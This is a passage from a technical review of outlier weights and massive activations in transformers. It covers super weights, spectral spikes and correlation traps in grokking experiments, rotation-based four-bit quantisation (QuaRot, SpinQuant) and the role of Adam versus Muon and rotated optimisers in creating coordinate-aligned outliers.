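Sun and colleagues call this a directional quadratic amplifier. A normalised vector h in Llama-2-7B has length 64, so (s · h)² is 4,096 when h points exactly along s and about 1 when h points in a random direction. Because the massive coordinates share the direction s, they all become large together on a few tokens.

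The paper reports that the down-projection contains anomalously large weights for these coordinates, and that the gate and up rows of the corresponding neurons are nearly parallel. Suppose a single neuron i does all the work, with g_i = as and u_i = bs. Then

λ_k = a × b × W_ki.

The gain is the product of the down-projection weight W_ki and two other numbers, so it can be very large even if W_ki is below the threshold for a spike in its matrix. The formula also explains why massive activations at different coordinates keep nearly fixed ratios, since these are the ratios of the weights in column i.

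Nearly every token can trigger the amplifier from the first position. Sun and colleagues tested all 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B's vocabulary in that position, and 99.65% of them developed massive activations. The first token attends only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns it towards s.

Large activations can also form without a gated MLP, however. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied the design of this layer. The largest activation was 3,818 with the usual gated MLP, 688 when a single linear map replaced it, and 637 when extra attention layers replaced it. Without a nonlinear MLP, the large values build up gradually over several layers, whereas the amplifier in Llama-2-7B produces them in one step.

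#### Why the results don't conflict

Zagitov and colleagues decomposed the stored down-projection W, while Wang and colleagues decomposed L and F, which are products that include the down-projection as one factor. Multiplying matrices changes which directions have the largest singular values, so a weight that doesn't stand out in the singular value decomposition of W can still determine the leading singular vector of F.

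For a simple example, suppose W is noise except for a weight of 50σ in row i and column j. Its largest singular value stays at the bulk edge, 169σ, and column j has a length of about 81σ. Let the map that feeds the neurons stretch no vector by more than 1, except that neuron j also responds to a direction s with a strength of 20. The product of W and this map then contains the pattern

20 × (column j of W) × sᵀ,

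which has a strength of about 1,620σ. Everything else in the product is at most 169σ. The leading left singular vector of the product therefore points almost exactly along column j, though no singular value of W gives any sign that this column is special.

If neuron 7890 plays this role in Llama-2-7B, column 7890 of the down-projection should point along the observed direction of the massive activations. Li and colleagues found that neuron 7890 has unusually long gate and up vectors and responds strongly to the first token, which supports this. Wang and colleagues don't identify the neuron, and neither they nor Zagitov and colleagues compare the leading singular vector of F with those of W. The example only shows that both findings can hold at once.

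A linear approximation can capture the trigger and output directions of a quadratic amplifier, but not its rate of growth, because the SiLU gate makes the response one-sided. A purely quadratic response would be the same for h and −h, which a linear map cannot reproduce because it gives them opposite outputs. With the SiLU gate, when g_i and u_i are parallel, a large positive s · h produces a huge output and a large negative one produces almost nothing. A straight line fitted to this curve therefore slopes upwards.

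The leading left singular vector of F is very probably localised, because a massive residual vector has nearly all its length on a few coordinates and the leading vector of the whole layer lies within about 6 degrees of it. The input-side trigger direction s could be localised or spread out. Wang et al. and Sun et al. show that it exists and works as a trigger, but they don't report its inverse participation ratio.

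### Activation matrices are nearly rank one

Massive activations do produce a clear outlying singular value in a matrix of activations, as opposed to weights. Let X contain the residual vectors of one text at one layer, with a row x_t for each token, starting at t = 0. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that X must be close to a rank-one matrix if x_0 has a very large norm.

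Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Multiplying X by the unit vector along x₀ gives each token's component in that direction. The first token contributes M to the squared length of the result, and the others contribute αR, where α is the fraction of their squared length that lies along x₀. The largest singular value of X is at least as large as this, so

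s₁² ≥ M + αR.

The squares of all the singular values add up to M + R, so the square of the largest one is at least (M + αR)/(M + R) of the total. If the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of 999 others, this lower bound is about 91% even when the others are all perpendicular to it.

The bound is nearly exact in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, where massive activations are present. Averaged over 100 texts, s₁² was almost equal to both M and M + R in these layers. The left singular vector of this spike in X is concentrated on the first token, and the right one is the direction of that token's residual vector, which lies mostly along a few coordinates, so both vectors are localised.

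Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the cause in Llama-3-8B by removing what the first MLP layer adds to the first token. They measured the spread of the spectrum by its entropy, which is zero for a rank-one matrix. The entropy normally fell to 0.02 bits in the middle layers, but it stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits after the removal. In models that build up massive activations in several layers, such as Pythia-410M, they had to remove the contributions from all of those layers to get the full effect.

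Models can also work without such extreme values if their design discourages them from the start. Sun and colleagues trained a version of their 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation step after each layer. Its largest activation was 520, compared with 3,818 in the original, and its perplexity was slightly better, at 9.8 instead of 10.1.

An outlying singular value in the activations is not evidence of one in the weights. If a layer multiplied every residual vector by an orthogonal matrix, the outputs would have exactly the same singular values as the inputs, including the dominant one, even though the singular values of the weight matrix are all equal. An outlying singular value in a weight matrix also has little effect on activations that have almost no component along its right singular vector.

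## What survives when a matrix's entries are shuffled

A spike in a trained matrix can come from one very large weight or from thousands of ordinary weights arranged in a pattern. Randomly shuffling the matrix's entries helps tell these apart, because shuffling moves the large weight without changing its size but breaks up most patterns. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) introduced the name "correlation trap" for a spike that is present in the shuffled matrix.

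### How the test works

Prakash and Martin describe the test in five steps:

1. Take one weight matrix from a trained network.
2. Move all its entries to random positions.
3. Compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix.
4. Fit the Marchenko–Pastur curve to them, which gives an estimate of σ and of the bulk edge.
5. Count the singular values that exceed the edge by more than the small random variation expected there.

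WeightWatcher, an open-source program that Martin develops, carries out these steps automatically.

Shuffling preserves the list of weights, so the mean, the standard deviation, the kurtosis and the largest weight stay the same. It destroys any pattern in which weights share a row or column and in how their signs line up. In a large matrix, the shuffled entries behave almost like independent draws from the list. Independent entries can produce a spike only if their mean is far enough from zero or some of them are larger than the detection threshold.

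### Which patterns survive

The table shows what shuffling does to six patterns in a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix of noise, whose bulk edge is at 169σ.

| Pattern added to the noise | Top singular value before | Top singular value after | Trap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 200σ | 237σ | 237σ | yes |
| One weight of 50σ | 169σ | 169σ | no |
| Sixteen weights of 25σ in one row | 172σ | 169σ | no |
| A row with five times the usual standard deviation | 529σ | 169σ | no |
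| 0.1σ added to every weight | 683σ | 683σ | yes |
| 0.1σ added or subtracted, with the signs in a balanced rank-one pattern | 683σ | 170σ | no |

The row with the large standard deviation produces a strong spike, but shuffling scatters its 11,008 weights among 45 million others. The largest weight from that row is about 20σ, far below the threshold of 82σ. Together, the row's weights raise the variance of the whole matrix by only 0.6%.

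The shuffle test therefore distinguishes spikes that depend only on the values of the weights from spikes that also depend on how the weights are arranged. It doesn't distinguish structure tied to particular coordinates from structure that isn't. A large weight and a large row are both tied to particular coordinates, but only the spike from the large weight survives shuffling. Likewise, a shared mean and a pattern with mixed signs both involve every coordinate, but only the spike from the mean survives.

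The mixed-sign pattern disappears completely only if its signs are balanced. If 60% of the row signs and 60% of the column signs are positive, the pattern's mean is 4% of the size of its entries. This mean is too small to produce a spike when the entries are 0.1σ, but at 0.5σ it would produce a trap much weaker than the original spike.

The number of traps also depends on the coordinates in which the matrix is written. Rotating a matrix that contains one weight of 200σ leaves the singular values unchanged but spreads the weight over all the entries. Shuffling the rotated matrix then produces no traps.

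Shuffling can also reveal a large weight that is hidden in the original spectrum. For example, a weight of 200σ is hidden when the singular values of learned patterns fill the spectrum up to 300σ. If these patterns make up half of the total squared weight, shuffling turns them into extra noise. The bulk edge is then at 239σ, and the large weight produces a singular value of about 273σ, with no others near it.

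#### Predicting the result without computing singular values

For a large matrix, comparing the largest weight with σ(mn)^(1/4) and the mean with σ/(mn)^(1/4) is enough to predict whether there will be a trap. Prakash and Martin argue against looking at the largest weights directly, because any cutoff would be arbitrary and depend on the network's scale and architecture. The detection threshold avoids this problem because it accounts for the matrix's scale and shape.

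*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) proves that a weight larger than the bulk edge must produce a trap, since no weight can exceed the top singular value. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. In the example above, it requires a weight of 169σ when 82σ is enough. The paper also mistakenly equates this condition with the BBP threshold, which is the lower value, 82σ.

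According to Prakash and Martin, the traps in their experiments more often come from several moderately large weights than from a single huge one. If none of these weights exceeds the threshold alone, a trap forms only when some of them land in the same row or column by chance, which happens easily in a small matrix. Twenty large weights scattered over a 200 × 200 matrix form about two pairs that share a row or column on average, whereas in the 4,096 × 11,008 matrix the chance of at least one such pair is about 6%. Repeating the shuffle distinguishes the two causes, because a trap caused by one weight far above the threshold appears every time, while one caused by a chance pair appears only in some shuffles.

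### Why Martin and Hinrichs looked for traps

SETOL is a theory of why some trained layers generalise better than others to data outside the training set. It rates a layer by the upper tail of its spectrum, on the assumption that the large singular values come from correlations the layer has learned. Martin and Hinrichs used shuffling to find large singular values with a different origin.

They suggest two explanations for traps. Training may produce spuriously large weights when it fails to find useful correlations, or the matrix's mean, which training doesn't explicitly control, may shift harmlessly. They also report that smaller batches or higher learning rates can produce traps and make the model perform worse, but they explicitly do not claim that every trap is a sign of poor generalisation.

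They treat the two sources of traps as one by saying that a trap implies an unusually large mean. But a single weight can produce a trap while hardly affecting the mean. In one collapsed network, for example, Prakash and Martin found a weight of about −14.78 in a layer of 156,800. It changes the layer's mean by less than 0.0001, while a shared mean would have to be about 0.008 to produce a spike if the other weights still had their initial spread.

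### The grokking experiments

In grokking, a network first fits its training data almost perfectly while doing poorly on test data, and much later its test accuracy rises sharply. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, continued training long after this rise and found that test accuracy could fall again while training accuracy stayed perfect. They called this anti-grokking.

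Their network had three linear layers, with 200 neurons in each hidden layer. They trained it for 10 million steps on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, 100 per digit. They started with weights eight times the usual size and did not use weight decay, a common technique that continually shrinks the weights. Test accuracy peaked after about 1 million steps and then fell to about 50%. The 2026 paper describes this as a collapse to chance, but guessing among ten digits would give 10%.

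The two 2026 papers added a one-layer transformer that learns to add two numbers modulo 113. Its average test accuracy was 40% before grokking, 97% during it and 68% afterwards. The later paper also included an eight-layer GPT-2-style model, trained for 1.5 million steps on an artificial set of facts about 2,000 entities. This model had to combine two facts it had learned separately to answer the test questions.

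| Experiment and matrix | Traps before grokking | Traps during grokking | Traps in anti-grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 ± 5.6 |
| MNIST, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST with weight decay, first layer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| MNIST with weight decay, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Modular addition, mean of eight matrices | 0 | 0 | 4.88 |

In the GPT-2-style model, Prakash and Martin also found that traps increased as test accuracy declined, though they show this only in a graph.

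Two of the zeros are uncertain. For the MNIST run without weight decay, one table in the 2025 paper lists one trap in each of the two layers at peak test accuracy, but the paper's text and another table list none, and the 2026 papers report zero. If the count of one were correct, the second layer would have had one trap both at peak test accuracy and after the collapse.

The 2025 paper relied mainly on a different measure, the exponent α of a power law fitted to the upper tail of the unshuffled spectrum. During the collapse, the average α fell from 2.9 to 1.1 in the MNIST network but rose from 2.02 to 3.89 in the modular addition network. The number of traps rose in both, so it was the more consistent signal. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (Martin, 2026) adds that in the MNIST run the traps appeared as soon as test accuracy began to drop, while α fell below 2 only later.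 Martin treats traps and low α as separate phenomena, because the unshuffled spectrum can have a very heavy tail even when there are no traps.

#### Are large weights the cause?

The reported weights fit the theory well in the first MNIST layer. Assuming PyTorch's usual settings, this layer's weights started with a standard deviation of about 0.165, which gives a detection threshold of about 3.3 for a 200 × 784 matrix. After the collapse, the layer contained weights of about −14.78 and 5.67, and either would produce a trap if the spread of the other weights had not changed. The most extreme weight in the second layer was about −4.68, which in magnitude is only just above that layer's threshold of 4.6. If the other weights had spread out during training, the threshold would have risen past this weight's magnitude.

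For the first layer after the collapse, Prakash and Martin report nine traps and a gap of 0.30 between the cumulative distribution of the eigenvalues and that of the fitted Marchenko–Pastur curve. Nine outliers among 200 eigenvalues can account for at most 0.045 of that gap. The rest must come from the bulk, so the curve no longer describes the bulk well and the estimate of its edge is less reliable.

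#### The two controls

Weight decay reduced the average number of traps in the first layer from 7.5 to 2, and test accuracy stayed close to its peak. This fits the idea that traps accompany overfitting, but weight decay shrinks large weights directly, so it would probably reduce the number of traps whether or not they cause harm. The network also performed well despite having three traps, and its second layer had as many traps as the collapsed network's second layer.

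The other control tests whether traps merely reflect larger weights overall. Prakash and Martin changed the scaling factor to 4, which altered the overall size of the weights, and again found traps only in anti-grokking, with an average of 4.56 per layer. But the overall size of the weights also rose in that phase, from 16.8 to 27.6, so this run cannot rule out that explanation. A simpler argument rules it out: multiplying a matrix by a constant changes its singular values and its bulk edge by the same factor, so the number of traps stays the same.

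The averages from this control also include 5.5 traps in what appears to be the output layer. That layer has only ten singular values, too few for a meaningful fit to the Marchenko–Pastur curve.

### Do traps signal overfitting?

The absence of traps doesn't show that a network generalises. Before grokking, the modular addition network had perfect training accuracy, 40% test accuracy and no traps. Prakash and Martin accept this and limit their claim to overfitting that sets in after a network has learned to generalise.

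A trap does not by itself show that something is wrong. Prakash and Martin replaced individual traps with random vectors and measured the change in the network's test accuracy. They call a trap benign if the change is negligible and harmful if accuracy changes noticeably in either direction, so a trap that the network needs also counts as harmful. Replacing most traps either lowered test accuracy further or had very little effect, so many of the "harmful" traps seem to have been useful to the network.

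They also propose a way to classify traps without test data. They feed random inputs to the network with and without the trap and compare the output probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. Within a given network, traps with a higher divergence also caused larger changes in test accuracy when replaced. The divergence thus measures how much a trap matters to the network, but not whether it helps or harms it.

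The best evidence of damage comes from the MNIST network. When Prakash and Martin scrambled the pixels of images after the collapse, the network assigned most of the images to a few digits, especially 5. They also gave it random noise with the same mean and variance as real images, and it classified almost all of the noise as a 5. Replacing one trap direction in the first layer substantially reduced the bias towards 5. When they removed a localised trap and resumed training, the trap usually came back.

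Prakash and Martin also show that the leading right singular vector of the first layer came to resemble a digit, which they interpret as a memorised example. This vector belongs to the original matrix, and its digit shape depends on which weights connect to which pixels. Shuffling destroys that arrangement, so the trap cannot be the digit pattern. Prakash and Martin similarly describe the trap as a diagnostic, not as the learned pattern. The shuffled spectrum reveals the unusually large weights that developed alongside the digit shape.

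#### Localised and condensed traps

Prakash and Martin distinguish two ways a trap can dominate a matrix. In a localised trap, a few coordinates hold most of the singular vector's squared length. In a condensed trap, the vector may be spread over many coordinates, but its singular value is much larger than the others. Their example of condensation is a matrix whose entries are all equal.

These correspond closely to the two sources of traps. One large weight gives a localised trap, and a shared mean gives a condensed one. Subtracting the mean before shuffling removes the condensed trap and leaves the localised one. A trap from a weight just above the threshold can look like a mixture because much of its singular vector is still noise.

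Prakash and Martin found that a trap's localisation, meaning how few weights it depends on, was of only limited use for predicting whether the trap was harmful, and that the relationship varied between experiments. They don't report figures for this comparison.

#### Traps in GPT-OSS

Prakash and Martin also applied the test to gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models whose weights OpenAI has released. They found many traps and suggest that large language models may be overfitting their training data. They did not replace any of these traps or measure their effect on the models' outputs, and they describe the result as "screening evidence only".

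Super weights may also explain at least some of these traps, since a super weight above the detection threshold would count as one. A language model cannot work properly without its super weights, so finding a trap in a released model is a reason to locate the weights responsible and test what they do, but not to remove them.

All of these papers share one author, Charles Martin, and four of them use results from the same MNIST experiment. Prakash and Martin say that their results held across random seeds and repeated shuffles, but they give no numbers for either check. Other researchers could test the central claim without much computing power, because the main MNIST run took about 11 hours on a single Nvidia Quadro P2000 graphics card.

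## What changes when a network is rotated or trained with another optimiser

Rotating the residual stream preserves the function a network computes, as long as all its matrices rotate together. The rotation scrambles the entries of the weight matrices as thoroughly as shuffling would, although shuffling would ruin the network. After the rotation, a super weight no longer stands out among the entries, but the singular values don't change.

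Engineers use such rotations to store language models in fewer bits. Other researchers have rotated networks during training, or replaced the optimiser, to find out why outliers line up with individual coordinates.

### Removing the gains, then rotating

RMSNorm, the normalisation step in most current language models, multiplies each coordinate k by a learned gain g_k. Unequal gains would interfere with a rotation, so the procedure has two steps:

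1. Multiply column k of every matrix that reads the normalised vector by g_k, and set all the gains to 1.
2. Rotate the residual stream with an orthogonal matrix R, so that every reading matrix W becomes WRᵀ and every writing matrix W, including the embeddings, becomes RW.

In Llama-style models, *DFRot* (2024) folds the normalisation gains into the query, key, value, gate and up matrices. The final output matrix also takes its input from the residual stream. *GLF-Q* (2026) applies the same procedure to an image classifier and folds the inverse rotation into the classification head.

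Elhage and colleagues tried the second step, random rotation, on a model that had a single learned scale instead of separate gains and so needed no folding. The rotations raised its test loss, about 3.02, by much less than the loss differs between two random seeds. Rounding errors account for the increase.

#### Folding the gains changes the singular values

Rotating the network leaves every singular value unchanged, but folding in the normalisation gains does not, because it scales the columns of the matrices that read from the residual stream by different amounts. A query matrix therefore has different singular values before and after folding, even though the network computes the same function.

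Folding the gains into a matrix can determine whether it has an outlier. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) found that the coordinate with the largest activation in a small model had a gain of 0.69, compared with a median of about 1.25 for ordinary coordinates. Suppose the corresponding column of an up-projection is as long as the others before folding, and all the other gains are 1.25. Folding then reduces its squared length to 30% of theirs. In a noise matrix with four times as many rows as columns, a column produces an unusually small singular value once its squared length falls below 50% of the others', so the folded matrix would have an outlier that the stored matrix lacks.

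Folding doesn't affect the down-projection, because that matrix only writes to the residual stream, but its spectrum isn't unique either. In a gated MLP, halving a neuron's row in the up-projection and doubling its column in the down-projection leaves every output unchanged. In Llama-2-7B's down-projection, this would raise a weight of 60σ, which is below the detection threshold of 82σ, to 120σ, which is well above it. Whether a spike appears therefore depends partly on how training divided the neuron's strength between the two matrices.

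### What happens to a super weight

Let θe_ie_jᵀ be a single large weight that connects neuron j to residual coordinate i. Rotating the residual stream turns it into

θ(Re_i)e_jᵀ,

which is a column. Its m entries have a typical size of θ/√m, and all of them still belong to neuron j. A second rotation Q on the neuron side gives θ(Re_i)(Qe_j)ᵀ, whose entries have a typical size of θ/√(mn) and fill the whole matrix.

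The size of the largest entry after a rotation depends on R. A Hadamard matrix scaled to be orthogonal has entries of equal magnitude, so it spreads a single weight evenly. The table shows its effect on a weight of 200σ in a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix of Gaussian noise.

| Form of the matrix | Largest weight | Longest column | Left singular vector's largest share on one row | Right singular vector's largest share on one column | Top singular value |
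|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200σ | 210σ | 88% | 76% | 237σ |
| Residual side rotated | about 7σ | 210σ | under 1% | 76% | 237σ |
| Both sides rotated | about 6σ | about 67σ | under 1% | under 1% | 237σ |

After the residual rotation, a histogram of the weights shows almost no sign of the outlier, and the entry kurtosis falls from about 38 to 3.01. But column j is still more than three times as long as a normal column, and the top right singular vector still points to neuron j. The rotation therefore hides which residual coordinate the weight fed but not which neuron it came from. After both rotations, only the singular value remains unusual.

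A weight of 50σ disappears more completely. It produces no outlying singular value in the original matrix, and the residual rotation reduces it to 0.8σ per entry. Its column length could still reveal it, at 81σ instead of 64σ, but rotating the neuron side as well removes that difference.

Whether a network has a super weight therefore depends on the coordinates in which its weights are written. Setting one entry of the rotated column to zero changes the layer's output about 1/64 as much as deleting the original weight did, which is probably too little to severely damage the model. Causing the same damage would require subtracting the entire rotated pattern.

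### Rotating the neurons

The residual rotation costs nothing when the model runs, because the weight matrices absorb it. The nonlinear function prevents this for the neurons. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, get round the problem by inserting a rotation after the nonlinearity. If z contains the neurons' values and H is an orthogonal matrix, then

Wz = (WHᵀ)(Hz).

Each time the network runs, it computes Hz and multiplies it by the stored matrix WHᵀ. With the residual rotation included, the stored down-projection is RWHᵀ, as in the last row of the table. The neurons are still a privileged basis, but H is now applied between them and the stored weights.

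An arbitrary 11,008 × 11,008 rotation would take about 121 million multiplications per token, more than the down-projection itself. A Hadamard rotation takes far fewer operations because Hadamard matrices have a recursive structure. When the length d is a power of two, the transform takes about d log₂ d operations. For other lengths, one can combine a power-of-two transform with a known Hadamard matrix smaller than d × d.

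Attention uses both rotations merged into the weights and rotations applied at run time. Between the value matrix and the attention-output matrix, each head only averages vectors from different tokens, so the two matrices can absorb a rotation and its inverse. *ConQuR* (2026) therefore merges this rotation into the weights. It rotates the queries and keys at run time, because their rotation must come after a position-dependent operation that acts in fixed coordinates. *DartQuant* (2025) does the same.

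### How much rotation helps when a model has few bits

Quantisation stores numbers as small integers multiplied by a common step size. Four bits allow only 16 levels, and the largest number usually sets the step. If a weight of 200σ shares its step with the rest of the matrix, the step is about 29σ and every ordinary weight rounds to zero. If the largest weight is 7σ, the step is about 1σ. Practical methods give each row or group of weights its own step, so an outlier reduces precision only for the weights in its own row or group.

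Ashkboos and colleagues measure incoherence, the largest weight divided by the root-mean-square weight, following an earlier method, QuIP. For the matrix above, incoherence falls from 200 to about 7 and then to about 6. Large activations cause the same problem as large weights and tend to be worse.

Ashkboos and colleagues used rotations to quantise all the weights and activations of Llama-2-70B to four bits. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99% of its zero-shot accuracy. With six or eight bits, simple rounding to the nearest level caused no loss in Llama-2 models. In their plot, the MLP inputs in the tenth layer of Llama-2-7B have clear outliers before the rotation and none afterwards.

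*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on the same 1.4-billion-parameter architecture, including training with Adam, the usual optimiser, and training with a recipe designed to prevent outliers.

| Four-bit method | Perplexity, Adam-trained model | Perplexity, outlier-free model |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest level | 14,476 | 45.9 |
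| Rotation inside the MLP only | 4,794 | 19.3 |
| GPTQ, a more careful way of rounding weights | 3,723 | 14.3 |
| QuaRot | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| SpinQuant, which learns its rotations | 14.9 | 13.7 |

QuaRot normally uses GPTQ for the weights, but GPTQ alone left the Adam-trained model useless, so most of the improvement comes from the rotations. The rotations help the outlier-free model far less because it has little for them to remove.

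The rotated matrices have the same singular values as the originals, apart from changes due to the folded gains. Singular-value statistics therefore can't explain why one form of the model still works after four-bit rounding and the other doesn't.

#### Where rotation alone is not enough

A rotation spreads a large value across the coordinates but doesn't change the vector's length. If one of 11,008 neurons has a value of 1,000, a Hadamard rotation adds a contribution of about 9.5 in size to every coordinate, which can still obscure the contributions of neurons with values below one. *SmoothRot* (2025) therefore rescales the inputs of the down-projection before rotating them, which reduces neuron values that often exceed 1,000 and moves the difference into the weights. Together, scaling and rotation bring these values below 0.5, more than 30 times lower than with QuaRot alone. At four bits,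 this closes 10–30% of the remaining gap to the unquantised model.

Eight-bit models can need rotation too. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) describes a chip that runs a translation model and uses one step size for the whole residual stream. Rotating the stream raised its signal-to-noise ratio from about 24 to 36 decibels at every encoder layer, equivalent to roughly two extra bits, and changed the output from nonsense to the exact reference translation.

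### Why the outliers line up with coordinates

Since a transformer works equally well in rotated coordinates, something in training must favour the original ones. Elhage and colleagues tested the obvious possible causes on their 200-million-parameter model, in which a typical layer had 20–60 outlying coordinates out of 1,280. Replacing the normalisation with one that treats all directions equally did not help, and if anything made the activations more heavy-tailed.

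Next they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In one, all the layers used the same rotation. The residual stream then had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, the value expected when there are no preferred axes, but the heavy tails reappeared when they measured the vectors in the layers' own coordinates. In the other model, each read from or write to the residual stream used a different rotation, and only slight tails remained. Both models matched the original's loss.

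The outliers therefore follow the coordinates in which the layers store their weights, and appear only when many layers share them. Elhage and colleagues provisionally concluded that Adam was responsible. The equal losses also show that the model does not need its outliers to lie on coordinate axes.

#### What Adam does differently

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the weights rotates the whole training run. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the root mean square of that weight's recent gradients. On the first step, every weight therefore moves by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient.

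The direction of Adam's step depends on the coordinates used for the weights. If two weights have gradients 1 and 0.01, SGD moves almost entirely along the first axis, while Adam takes a step proportional to (1, 1). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the gradients become about 0.71 and −0.70. Adam again takes steps of equal size along both axes, but in the original coordinates the combined step is (√2, 0).

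Muon, a newer optimiser, replaces a gradient matrix G = USVᵀ with approximately UVᵀ. This makes the singular values of the update roughly equal, whereas Adam evens out the sizes of its entries. Rotating G rotates Muon's update in the same way, so Muon has no preferred coordinates.

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple stories, using either Adam or SGD plus momentum. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of its activations rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

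Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well when the parameter space is randomly rotated. Rotating all the parameters together slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model by 16% and of a small image transformer by 96%, but a narrower kind of rotation did no harm.

#### Rotated Adam

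*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam to the rotated gradient, and rotates the resulting step back. The paper tested it on a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model, together with a change to attention that lets a head attend to nothing. In ordinary attention, each head's attention weights must add up to one, and much of that weight ends up on the first token.

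| Optimiser | Normalisation gains | Attention | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one shared | modified | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432 |
| RMSProp | one shared | modified | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | one shared | modified | 25.3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared | modified | 26.8 | 3.0 | 44 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared | ordinary | 27.3 | 323.0 | 726 |
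| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | modified | 26.7 | 380.9 | 737 |

With the other two changes in place, switching from Adam to OrthoAdam removed the outliers with almost no increase in perplexity. But OrthoAdam did not remove them when either change was missing, so Adam cannot be the only cause. A separate gain for each coordinate can also make some coordinates stand out, whichever optimiser is used.

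Kaul and colleagues also ran longer experiments that measured the first token separately from the rest. In the GPT-2 model with ordinary attention, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis on later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but on the first token only from 514.9 to 446.4. This suggests that the optimiser causes much of the outlying activity across the text, while attention causes the extreme values on the first token. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone made no difference to either, possibly because the two architectures differ in other ways.

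#### Activations' singular values limit their kurtosis

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, give a formula that links activation outliers to singular values. Let X be a matrix of T residual vectors with d coordinates, scaled so that its average squared entry is 1. Write c_jk for the average over tokens of coordinate j times coordinate k. Their kurtosis is the average of c_jj² over the d coordinates. Adding up the squares of all the averages gives

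Σ_j c_jj² + Σ_{j≠k} c_jk² = (s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ + …)/T²,

where the s_k are the singular values of X. A rotation doesn't change the right-hand side. It can only move the total between the terms with equal indices, which make up the kurtosis, and the terms with different indices, which measure correlations between coordinates.

The singular values therefore set a ceiling on the kurtosis, and the coordinates determine how close it comes. For a rank-one activation matrix, the ceiling is d. The kurtosis equals d if all the vectors lie along one coordinate axis, about 3 if they lie along a random direction, and 1 if all coordinates contribute equally. (This kurtosis averages over tokens first, so its values aren't directly comparable with those of Kaul and colleagues.)

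*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) uses this formula to compare Adam with SOAP, an optimiser that applies Adam's scaling in a rotated basis derived from the gradients. The paper argues that Adam tends to increase the terms with equal indices, while SOAP can also increase the correlations. It proves that, for small steps, the main contribution to kurtosis growth is no larger on average with SOAP than with Adam. It studies image-compression networks, so its results are only indirect evidence about language models.

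He and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model using SOAP and a transformer layer without standard normalisation. Storing the model's weights and activations in eight bits raised its perplexity from 14.71 to 14.87, whereas the perplexity of an ordinary model trained with Adam rose from 16.00 to 63.4. The two models differ in both optimiser and architecture, and in separate runs with Adam, the new layer alone lowered the kurtosis by up to four orders of magnitude.

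#### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

Park and colleagues' recipe trains everything except the embeddings with Muon, gives each normalisation step a single gain, and adds learned matrices after the embedding and before the output layer to spread out any large values that the embeddings introduce. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens to compare these three changes.

| Training | Excess kurtosis | Mean score, 16 bits | Mean score, 4 bits | Perplexity, 4 bits |
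|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 26.8 | about 80,000 |
| Muon | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 29.0 | about 10,000 |
| Muon with both other changes | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 19.6 |

Muon alone barely reduced the kurtosis. With only one of the other two changes added, it was still 66.69 or 703.23, depending on the change. Park and colleagues didn't test Adam with both changes, so we can't tell whether Muon is necessary. Their experiment shows that a model of this size can work without outliers, and the result held when they trained on a trillion tokens. The final model scored 35.7 on average at four bits, compared with 26.5 for an Adam-trained model.

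The outlier-free model still had attention sinks. The large values in its queries and keys were spread over many coordinates instead of a few, so a network can direct attention to the first token without a massive activation.

#### Activations without outliers, but what about the weights?

All these optimiser comparisons measured activations. Kaul and colleagues also mention that the largest weights in their Adam-trained models act on the same coordinates as the activation outliers, but they don't report the sizes of those weights.

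A network can have low activation kurtosis and still have unusually large parameters. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) trained a 24-billion-parameter model with an extra learned scale for each coordinate before normalisation. Activation outliers surged in the first 10% of training and then faded, while some learned scales grew large. The paper suggests that the parameters had absorbed the outliers. This model lost 2.76 points when quantised to four bits, more than twice the 1.23 points lost by a version that adjusts its scales to each input.

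None of these studies computed the singular values of the trained weight matrices, so they don't show whether an optimiser that removes activation outliers also changes the weights' spectra, or leaves them largely unchanged and only spreads out the singular vectors, as a rotation does. Comparing the spectra of Park and colleagues' two 1.4-billion-parameter models would be a good way to find out.

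### How massive activations form and grow

McClendon and colleagues followed massive activations throughout training and also measured weights. They trained models with 51 to 380 million parameters and analysed Pythia's public checkpoints. For each coordinate, they recorded the combined length across layers of its writer rows, the rows of the attention-output and down-projection matrices that feed it.

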